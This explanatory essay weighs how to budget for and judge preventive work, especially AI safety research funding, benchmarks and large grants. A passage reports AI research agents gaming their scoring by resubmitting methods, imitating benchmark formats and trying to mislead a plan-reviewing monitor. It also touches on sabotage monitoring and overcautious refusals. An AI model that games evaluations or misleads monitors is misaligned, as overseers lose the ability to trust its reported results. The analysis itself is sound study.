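They then assessed a programme to build vaccine factories and secure supplies before the next pandemic. It would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. The world could then make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited for a pandemic before building. After allowing for money saved later and income from renting out the factories, the programme adds $35 billion to expected costs and $539 billion to expected benefits. The expected net gain is $504 billion, counting only the next serious pandemic.

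Larger programmes bring larger gains, but each further dollar does less.

| Initial investment | Net gain over waiting | Gain per extra dollar of initial investment |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

The model therefore gives no reason to stop at $113 billion, although Glennerster and colleagues warn that political limits and rising costs might be reasons to. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were at least 20 times rarer than estimated, and an error that large is unlikely with four centuries of records.

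The historical record is less useful for estimating the risk of the very worst pandemics. In their main estimate, Glennerster and colleagues assume that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu. Without that limit, the expected loss rises from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion a year. More than half of the larger figure therefore comes from allowing for events that have never been observed. The historical pattern of severity may not apply to engineered pandemics at all.

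Commercial incentives don't make up for underinvestment in pandemic preparedness. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while one estimate put the social value of an additional year's capacity for a full course at $5,800 in early 2021. Free-riding between countries explains only part of the underinvestment, because the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, even if it prepared alone.

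Governments have funded much less than this since Covid-19. At the peak, factories made 580 million mRNA vaccine doses a month, and some were already closing when Glennerster and colleagues wrote. A new World Bank fund for pandemic prevention attracted about $2 billion in early pledges, which it spends on things like disease surveillance and laboratories. In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. At that rate, making two doses for 70% of the EU's population would take almost two years. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

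### Why voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians may have little to gain from preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied voting and federal disaster spending in US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's past voting.

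When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

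The neglected spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle, and about $15 in total. The single-cycle estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project might do less good than the best ones already funded. Still, the estimate was possible because floods and storms strike many counties every year.

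Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not preparedness or relief that benefited a whole community, such as money for clearing debris. Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they can't see the damage it prevented, but they could see the results of clearing debris and didn't reward that either. If the same is true of safety research, politicians might gain little from it even if somebody could prove that it worked.

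Later research is more encouraging. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that people oppose preparedness because they lack information or misunderstand its advantages, rather than because they lack personal experience of disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research suggesting that legislators underestimate public support. These findings don't necessarily contradict the election results, because people can support a policy when asked and still vote on other issues.

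### The Year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored a year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Before 2000, businesses and governments checked and repaired their systems. The US Commerce Department estimated that this cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster, and others that the danger had always been small.

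Both sides had evidence. Programmers could reproduce the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries that had done much less to prepare, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems.

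The quiet New Year in countries that prepared less for the year 2000 bug doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. These countries often depended less on computers, and they could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Those that started late could also learn from others which systems didn't need attention. Their quiet New Year was therefore partly a result of money spent elsewhere.

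It does suggest that some of the spending was unnecessary. The most important repairs may have been worth many times their cost while the last $20 billion achieved almost nothing. An organisation could have tested whether its repairs were needed by keeping an unrepaired copy of its system, disconnected from anything important, and recording what the copy did when the date changed. Without such records, people could keep interpreting the quiet day according to what they already believed.

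### Three tests for a preventive budget

Deterrence, asteroid defense and pandemic prevention differ in whether anyone knows how often the event would happen without the spending, whether something measurable rises and falls with the risk, and whether analysts can tell at what level of spending more money would add little.

| Field | Known base rate | Usable proxy | Point of diminishing returns |
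|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | No | Partly: measures destructive power, not its effect on an enemy's decisions | Yes for damage to industry, at about 200 to 400 delivered warheads |
| Asteroids | Yes, from estimates of their number and orbits | Yes: share found | Yes, by comparing telescopes |
| Pandemics | Yes for severities already seen | Yes: time needed to vaccinate most people | Partly: returns fall, but the model gives no stopping point below $113 billion |
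| Year 2000 fault | No, because the date came only once | Yes for individual systems: tests with the clock set forward | Not known at the time |
| AI catastrophe | No | Partly: tests of present models, which may not apply to later ones | Not known |

Of the three cases, AI safety is closest to nuclear deterrence, since both lack a base rate and rely on a measure of capability. Enthoven's analysts couldn't measure deterrence, but they knew where the factories were and how much damage a warhead would do, so they could plot destruction against the number of warheads. AI safety researchers could draw similar curves for particular safeguards. Suppose a monitoring system catches 80% of simulated sabotage attempts when a developer spends $1 million on checking, 90% at $2 million and 92% at $4 million. The developer then has good reason to stop at $2 million and spend the next $2 million on a different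 safeguard. As with assured destruction, somebody would still have to judge what level is enough.

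## Criteria for judging work whose results cannot be counted

Most safety research has no curve like the one for catching simulated sabotage, so funders have to judge it by something else, such as reviewers' scores or the applicant's past work. Researchers soon learn what a funder looks at, and some change their work to match.

### What a manager can see

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. He called the daily work "outputs", so his term covers more than the papers, methods and tools that a research project produces.

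| Type of agency | Work visible? | Outcome visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army in wartime |
| Coping | No | No | A school, or police on patrol |

Safety research can resemble any of these. A team that repairs a known fault is like a production agency, because its funder can watch the repair and test the result. A team hired to break into a developer's network does craft work, because nobody supervises each step but everyone can see whether it got in. If a team runs the same tests on every new model, the funder can check that it followed the procedure but not that the tests made a catastrophe less likely. A theorist who studies systems that nobody has built is closest to the coping type, because her funder can't tell whether a month without results was a necessary detour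 or a waste of time.

Wilson expected managers who can't see outcomes to concentrate on whether staff follow the rules. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) suggests looking at how private schools, colleges and hospitals cope with goals that are hard to define. But dissatisfied parents can move their child to another school, while the people safety research is supposed to protect can't tell whether it is protecting them and have no other supplier.

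### Why rewarding the countable part can backfire

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

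In the model, a worker divides her effort between tasks and receives

pay = fixed salary + *α*₁ × (measured result of task 1) + *α*₂ × (measured result of task 2),

where *α*₁ and *α*₂ are bonus rates. In the simplest case, she minds only how much she works in total. She will then divide her time between the tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on both. If nobody can measure the second task, *α*₂ has to be zero, and any bonus for the first draws her away from the second. When both tasks matter enough, the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the first task is easy to measure and she would respond strongly to a bonus.

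Suppose a safety researcher works 40 hours a week. She can try to raise a benchmark score or look for dangerous behavior that no benchmark covers, and the value of each task is the square root of the hours she spends on it. On a fixed salary, she willingly spends 20 hours on each, as the funder asks, for a total value of 8.9. A bonus for the benchmark score leads her to spend all 40 hours on it, and the total value falls to 6.3. Even if the bonus also makes her work 50 hours, the value is only 7.1, and she would have to work 80 hours to get back to 8.9.

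Researchers often care about the problem itself, so a small bonus usually won't make them neglect work it doesn't reward. But even a researcher on a fixed salary has an incentive to put publishing first if her next job depends on how many papers she publishes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first. A safety funder could pay one group by results to improve defences against known attacks and give another a fixed grant to look for unknown ones. The model also implies that employers should restrict outside work most where performance is hardest to measure. A funder might therefore limit a theorist's consulting but place no limits on an engineer once the agreed repair works.

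### Asking experts

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required US agencies to set yearly performance goals, in numbers if possible, and report whether they had met them. This was awkward for agencies that fund basic research, because they can't promise a discovery within a given year. *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), a National Academies committee's response to the problem, concluded that agencies could still evaluate basic research every year. Panels of experts should judge the research on its quality, its relevance to the agency's mission, and whether it was among the best in the world. Agencies could not judge it each year by its practical results, because those might take decades.

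Experts can judge the quality of the output, such as whether a proof is valid or an experiment has proper controls. Relevance is more closely tied to the outcome, and the committee wanted potential users of the research to help judge it. To assess leadership, panels in several fields asked prominent researchers whom they would invite to speak at an imaginary conference, then counted how many of the people named were American.

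For safety research, relevance is the most important of the three and the hardest to judge. A correct theorem by a world leader in the subject is still useless if it rests on a mistaken picture of future AI systems. The field is small, so the experts may share the applicant's assumptions. A panel should therefore include people who accept that the risk is real but doubt the approach, as well as engineers who would have to use the result.

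The best evidence on whether expert judgement predicts good research comes from medicine. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents. This held after they controlled for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so the reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

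Later studies were less favorable. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data for grants that scored in the top 20% and found that scores were poor predictors of which grants would be most productive. In an experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 NIH applications, and reviewers who read the same application agreed no more than they would have by chance. NIH had eventually funded all 25, which makes disagreement more likely than if some had been hopeless. These results suggest that reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank the strong ones.

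The same evidence is less reassuring for safety funders, because citations are only a proxy. If a whole field favors a mistaken approach, its reviewers will give proposals for that approach high scores and its researchers will cite the resulting papers. The scores would then predict citations very well without predicting how much the research reduces risk.

### Backing people

A funder can also choose researchers and let them decide what to study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints biomedical scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. An ordinary National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant pays for a defined project over a shorter period. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career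 prizes and mostly relied on NIH money.

They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. One would expect both more hits and more flops from people who took more risks.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so some of the difference may come from talent that the comparison did not account for. Its scientists also had more money and prestige. The study shows that long, flexible funding can work well for people who have already done outstanding research, but it provides little evidence about how such funding would work for others.

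A funder can look at a researcher's record, but in AI safety that record is often short. Someone with an excellent record in machine learning may have poor judgement about which safety problems matter. A funder could start with a one-year grant and extend it to five if the researcher asks good questions, but it would still need experts to judge which questions are good.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder can draw lots among them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel decides only whether each proposal is feasible and potentially transformative, and the council picks the winners at random from those that qualify. In a survey of applicants, 63% thought random selection was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but 40% favored it for other types of grant.

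In a partial lottery, reviewers judge only whether each proposal meets a minimum standard, and winners are drawn at random from those that do. This can't predict which proposals will do best, but it spares reviewers from arguing over differences they can't detect and stops them from favoring famous applicants at the final stage. It may pass over a rare proposal that everyone recognizes as exceptional, but funders can avoid this by funding the few clear favorites directly and drawing lots only among the rest.

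For AI safety, the biggest advantage of a lottery may be that the losers form a comparison group. A training programme that drew lots among equally qualified applicants could compare how many winners and losers went on to work in the field. Small programmes could detect only large effects. With 20 people in each group, a difference between 80% and 50% would barely stand out from chance, while with 200 in each it would be unmistakable. Even then, the lottery would measure the programme's effect on careers, not on the risk of catastrophe.

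### Stating the argument and recording forecasts

Some funders ask applicants to explain, step by step, how their research would lower the risk. For a new monitoring method, there might be five steps: the method detects sabotage by today's models, it still works on later ones, a major developer adopts it, the developer acts on its warnings, and at least one of those warnings would otherwise have come too late. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

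A written chain shows a funder how the applicant reasons and which links might fail. If no developer would accept the cost of the monitor, the funder can find that out with an afternoon of phone calls. But there seems to be no good evidence that proposals with clearer chains lead to better research, and a persuasive writer can make every link sound likely. The requirement also suits basic research poorly, because such research often proves useful in a field the applicant did not anticipate.

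Grantmakers can test their own judgement by writing down forecasts, such as a 70% chance that a team will hire three researchers within a year. Open Philanthropy reported on 743 such forecasts by its staff in *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022). Events generally happened about as often as staff had predicted, but staff were overconfident when they put the chance above 90%. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), was about 0.22. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and lower is better, so the forecasts were only modestly informative. Staff usually judged whether their own forecasts had come true, and the scored forecasts were not a random sample.

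Forecasts are most useful when they concern an important step between the research and its intended effect. Both whether a team will publish two papers and whether two leading developers will be using its method within three years are easy to check, but the second is much more informative. Even so, a grantmaker who is consistently right about adoption still has no feedback on whether adoption prevents a catastrophe.

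### Paying in stages

Funders can pay for a small first stage and continue only if it meets certain conditions. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing a method worth $80 million. Its expected benefit is $8 million, so it isn't worth funding all at once. Now suppose a $2 million pilot would expose two-thirds of the projects that are going to fail. The funder would then pay the remaining $8 million only 40% of the time, and the expected cost would fall to

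$2 million + 0.4 × $8 million = $5.2 million.

The project is now worth funding, provided the pilot does not stop good projects as well. If it also stopped half of those that would have succeeded, the expected benefit would drop to $4 million, below the expected cost of $4.8 million.

The threat of being stopped can also change how people work. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso (2013) ran a laboratory experiment in which people managed a simulated lemonade stand and could either adjust a known strategy or try new ones. Those whose pay depended only on later results explored more and found better strategies than those paid for results throughout. Threatening to end the game early after poor results discouraged exploration. These findings agree with the HHMI study.

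Stopping conditions suit projects where an early test is informative. If a method for reading a model's internal states can't find a behavior that researchers have planted, funding it further is probably a mistake. In exploratory work, a funder could ask what the team has learned and whether it has changed its plans as a result, and accept a well-documented failure as a reason to continue.

### Requiring a share of the budget

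In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Like NATO's spending targets, this rule would measure spending rather than results.

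The rule doesn't require anyone to predict which projects will work, and if all developers have to follow it, none loses ground to rivals by complying. But one-third is a judgement rather than a calculation of where the next dollar stops being worthwhile, and nobody has shown that developers who spend a larger share produce safer models.

The spending target is also hard to police. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on AI research, of which $0.5 billion clearly goes to safety, and must raise its safety spending to $3.3 billion. If it relabels $2 billion of product reliability work as safety research, it has to find only another $0.8 billion. *Safetywashing* describes similar pressures on researchers, who may present ordinary capabilities work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and notes that people tend to accept whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

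Outsiders may not even know what a developer spends. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near that amount. An input target therefore needs an agreed definition of safety research and an auditor who can see the accounts.

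### Prizes and payment after the fact

A prize lets a funder pay for success without choosing who is most likely to achieve it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Officials didn't need to understand every proposal, because they could send a device on a voyage to the West Indies and compare its reading with the known longitude of the port. Even so, after John Harrison's watch succeeded, they argued with him for years about whether other makers could copy it.

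Advance purchase commitments work in a similar way. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers would be paid this money only for doses that met a specification set in advance. Trials could show whether a vaccine worked, so manufacturers knew what they had to achieve and donors knew what they were buying.

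No trial can show that a method prevents loss of control over a system that doesn't exist yet. If a funder offers $100 million for such a method, the judges will have to rely on arguments. If they receive 20 mistaken entries and have a 10% chance of accepting each, the chance that they accept at least one is 88%. A large prize makes this worse, because it attracts more entries and gives entrants more reason to hide weaknesses.

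Smaller prizes can work if the organizer is clear about what it is paying for. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 for proposals on how to get an AI system to report what it knows. The judges looked for a situation in which each proposed method would fail, and rewarded promising ideas that got past the objections they already had, rather than a solution. A funder could also hide a dangerous behavior in a model and pay the first team to find it. The funder would know the right answer, but a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

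A funder who pays after the fact has more time to judge the work. Ten years later, it may be obvious that developers use one method and have forgotten another. In the meantime, investors could support researchers in return for a share of the later reward. Paying later works for judging adoption, which people can observe, but not for judging the final outcome.

Payment after the fact also encourages reckless projects unless investors lose money when projects do harm. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good and a 10% chance of doing $50 million of harm. On average, it does $4 million of net harm. An investor who would receive $10 million if it goes well, and pay nothing if it goes badly, still expects to receive $1 million.

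### What safety benchmarks measure

AI developers and safety researchers use benchmarks more than any other proxy measure. *Safetywashing* tested these benchmarks in 2024, using chat models that are now several generations old. It combined 12 ordinary ability tests into one capability score for each model, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

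| Benchmark (higher score = safer) | What it is meant to test | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
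| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another. A developer could therefore raise its scores on benchmarks like the first three just by training a larger model. Larger models tended to do worse on the last two, so an improvement there is harder to attribute to model size. A funder can avoid much of this problem by testing the same model before and after applying a method, but *Safetywashing* found that researchers often abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular.

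More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they scored answers in the same format than if they claimed to test the same thing. On BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that developers report, accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

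Because the benchmarks agree only weakly, a funder can't treat one of them as the measure of bias. They may still be good benchmarks, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. The same data also illustrate Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so a funder who rewarded only refusals would probably get models that refuse too much.

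Tests of AI agents can be just as misleading. One benchmark in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory study by independent researchers, tested whether models could judge if records of an agent's actions were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although it would be useless. The smallest Llama model in the study ranked first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between those two abilities with only seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18.

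A benchmark can also accurately measure something that doesn't matter much. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks in predetermined ways, while two looked for unforeseen dangers. They also argue that refusal rates should account for how often people make each kind of request. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content. Because requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common, their formula implies that the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. Their table prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The adjusted rate still doesn't measure how many people the answers harm.

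### When AI systems do the countable research

The cost of improving benchmark scores is falling fast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), written partly by Anthropic staff, describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results.

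The study's scoring avoided several weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and an agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them. A method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 33% with an arithmetic mean but zero with a geometric mean. The evaluators rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and tested the best methods in simulated conversations.

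For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to larger models. The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had submitted ideas for seven of the problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also exaggerated because it was the best of about 150 attempts per problem, just as the best-looking proposal in a pile tends to disappoint. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

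The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, much as people might under the same scoring. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. A monitor caught these attempts, but it could have missed better-hidden ones.

This scoring method leaves out any research whose success a benchmark can't show. Discovering a new kind of failure earns no credit, because no benchmark for that failure exists yet. The method also misses failures that appear only after days of independent work, because each test lasts half an hour. It can't be used to assess a theory about systems much more capable than today's, or research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not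 extend to such open-ended work, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why automating alignment research could be dangerous even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes many tasks with no clear right answer, and people are poor at checking some of them. The AI systems might produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor the human reviewers notice, which would make developers more confident without making them any safer.

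Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measurable from unmeasurable work applies well here. If agents can improve known benchmarks for a few dollars an hour, a funder gets less from paying people to do the same and should spend more on looking for new failures and checking the agents' reasoning. It can measure part of the checking. If it plants 20 errors in research reports and reviewers find 12, it learns that they miss about 40% of errors of that kind, but not how many they miss of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

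## Paying for many likely failures, and how AI safety funders decide

Because reviewers are poor at picking the few proposals that will matter most, some funders practise hits-based giving. They fund many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Karnofsky proposed this approach in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value was high enough.

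Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the approach, compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so the organisation considers them equally promising.

A funder who makes one risky grant with a 10% chance of success will probably get nothing. With 20 such grants, the chance of at least one success is 88%, and with 50 it is over 99%. If the real chance of success is only 5%, the risky grants are half as good as the safe ones, and 20 of them would bring one success on average instead of two. The funder couldn't detect this from the results, because even at a 10% chance each, 20 grants produce one success or none 39% of the time. The funder would have to make about 100 grants before five successes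 instead of ten looked suspicious, and that assumes the funder can recognise a success.

Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. It still argues for taking risks, partly because governments have to justify their spending to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, while a philanthropist can back an odd idea for decades.

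The argument also relies on past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving about a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill, and the March of Dimes paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. One such success can make up for many failures. If Rockefeller's money deserves credit for only 1% of those billion lives, or 10 million, charities that save a life for $5,000 would need $50 billion to save as many.

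But people remember these cases because they worked, so they can't show how many equally bold grants failed. They also had visible results, such as the 1954 trial with more than a million schoolchildren that showed Salk's vaccine prevented polio. Coefficient Giving describes three recent hits in detail, and they are in protein design, housing reform and better conditions for farmed hens, not AI safety. It also lists misses. It has funded advances in gene-drive technology against malaria that haven't yet saved lives, and Congress never authorised most of the pandemic spending its grantees campaigned for.

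### What investors find out

Both the 2016 and the current versions compare hits-based giving to venture capital, where a few enormous successes earn most of the profit. An investor eventually learns which bets made money, because each company is sold, lists its shares or closes.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined its board. Someone who had invested $30 million in the company early on could judge the result by the value of their shares. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's value in November 2026 at 46.7% more than in March. The grant bought no shares, and it could be one of the field's largest successes or one of its worst mistakes, because people who know its history still disagree about whether it made AI safer or helped speed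 up the race to develop it.

The analogy fails in other ways too. A venture fund that chooses badly loses money and then clients, while a foundation can choose badly for years if its donor stays confident. An investor can lose only the sum invested, but a safety project that leads a company to release a dangerous model could cause harm far greater than the money spent on it.

Success in venture capital may owe less to bold judgement than the comparison suggests. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, wondered whether the stories about it suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. A commenter added that well-known firms see the best start-ups first, so they can do well with little research. Something similar may happen in AI safety, where a grant from the largest funder helps an organisation attract staff and other donors, and the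 resulting growth looks like evidence that the funder chose well.

Hurford proposed to settle the matter by adding up the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000 and dividing by everything they had spent. A foundation that spent $10 billion and saved 2 million lives through one project would match charities that save a life for $5,000, even if all its other grants failed. The detailed plan was to compare 40 grants, half from funders who took risks and half from funders who preferred proven work, using judges who would not know which grants came from which group.

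He offered $2,000 for the study, which he expected to take about 70 hours. In August 2017 he reported that there was too little data, because most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the others' records usually began after 2000. The study would probably have overstated the success rate anyway, since half the sample was to be grants that looked most likely to have had a large effect.

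Funders could make such a count possible by publishing every grant with the result they hope for and a date for checking it. In AI safety, the count would show how often a method worked or a company adopted it. Hurford conceded that the value of reducing existential risk might never be known.

### Clear goals and theoretical work

Hits-based giving requires more than a large possible payoff. Coefficient Giving looks for important, neglected and tractable problems, people with strong records, and staff who know the field deeply. It considers the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best. It does not seek consensus, because it thinks committees tend to filter out unusual ideas. It tries to fund only work with "clear goals and legible outputs", and turns down projects when it isn't sure what success would look like.

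Theoretical safety research can meet that demand for its outputs. One example is research on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both systems. But Resolution, the research organisation, points out that such a result is useless if practical training never reaches that strategy. A second project could therefore train small models by debate and test whether they reach it. A funder can say in advance what would count as success in each project.

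The goal is less clear. Resolution wants "higher confidence" that AI systems will behave as well in situations nobody controls as they do in tests. It hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training runs for long enough on enough data. Resolution acknowledges that the proofs would rest on assumptions about training that real neural networks may not satisfy. A funder could see confidence rise without learning whether the systems had become safer.

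Resolution would also count finding obstacles that show alignment is hard as progress. This is reasonable, since a convincing obstacle might persuade companies to slow down, but it makes failure hard to define, because a method that works and an argument that no method will work would both be successes. Coefficient Giving could make the goal clearer by asking which results would make Resolution abandon an approach and writing down the answer before the work begins.

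### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a small research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. The founders planned to raise $100 million to $150 million, hire 40 to 80 people within two years, and use AI agents to do much of the research. They describe their work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

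In July Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of this, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution says it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to confirmation, and that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at the start. Coefficient Giving writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it wants "to bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Neither organization estimates in its announcement how much the grant will reduce any risk.

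The public-goods argument supports the grant fairly well. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly unless a result could help someone build a dangerous system. Its founders think the AI companies have settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, so the companies would probably not pay for this much theory. However, some of the benefit may go to AI capabilities. Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which has made models better behaved but also much easier to sell.

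Researchers are not a public good, and since most of the founding team already worked on alignment, the grant partly moves people from one employer to another. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and that it could reduce opportunities for junior ones because it doesn't plan to train them. The grant also adds engineers, computing power, new recruits and the chance for scattered specialists to work together. These may add a great deal, but the grant buys less new research than the headline figure suggests.

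To match charities that save a life for $5,000, the grant would have to lower the risk of extinction by only about 4 in a million. If success would halve a 1% risk, Resolution needs about one chance in 1,300 of succeeding. If nine-tenths of the same progress would have happened anyway, it needs about one in 130. Many people who take the risk seriously would accept that its chances are at least that good, but hundreds of other proposals would pass the same test.

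Past work is more informative. Irving has led research teams at leading AI companies, and Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which has applied its theory to models with billions of parameters. Both have strong records, but their approach has a weaker one, as Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Their success in small groups is also limited evidence that they can run an organisation of 80 people.

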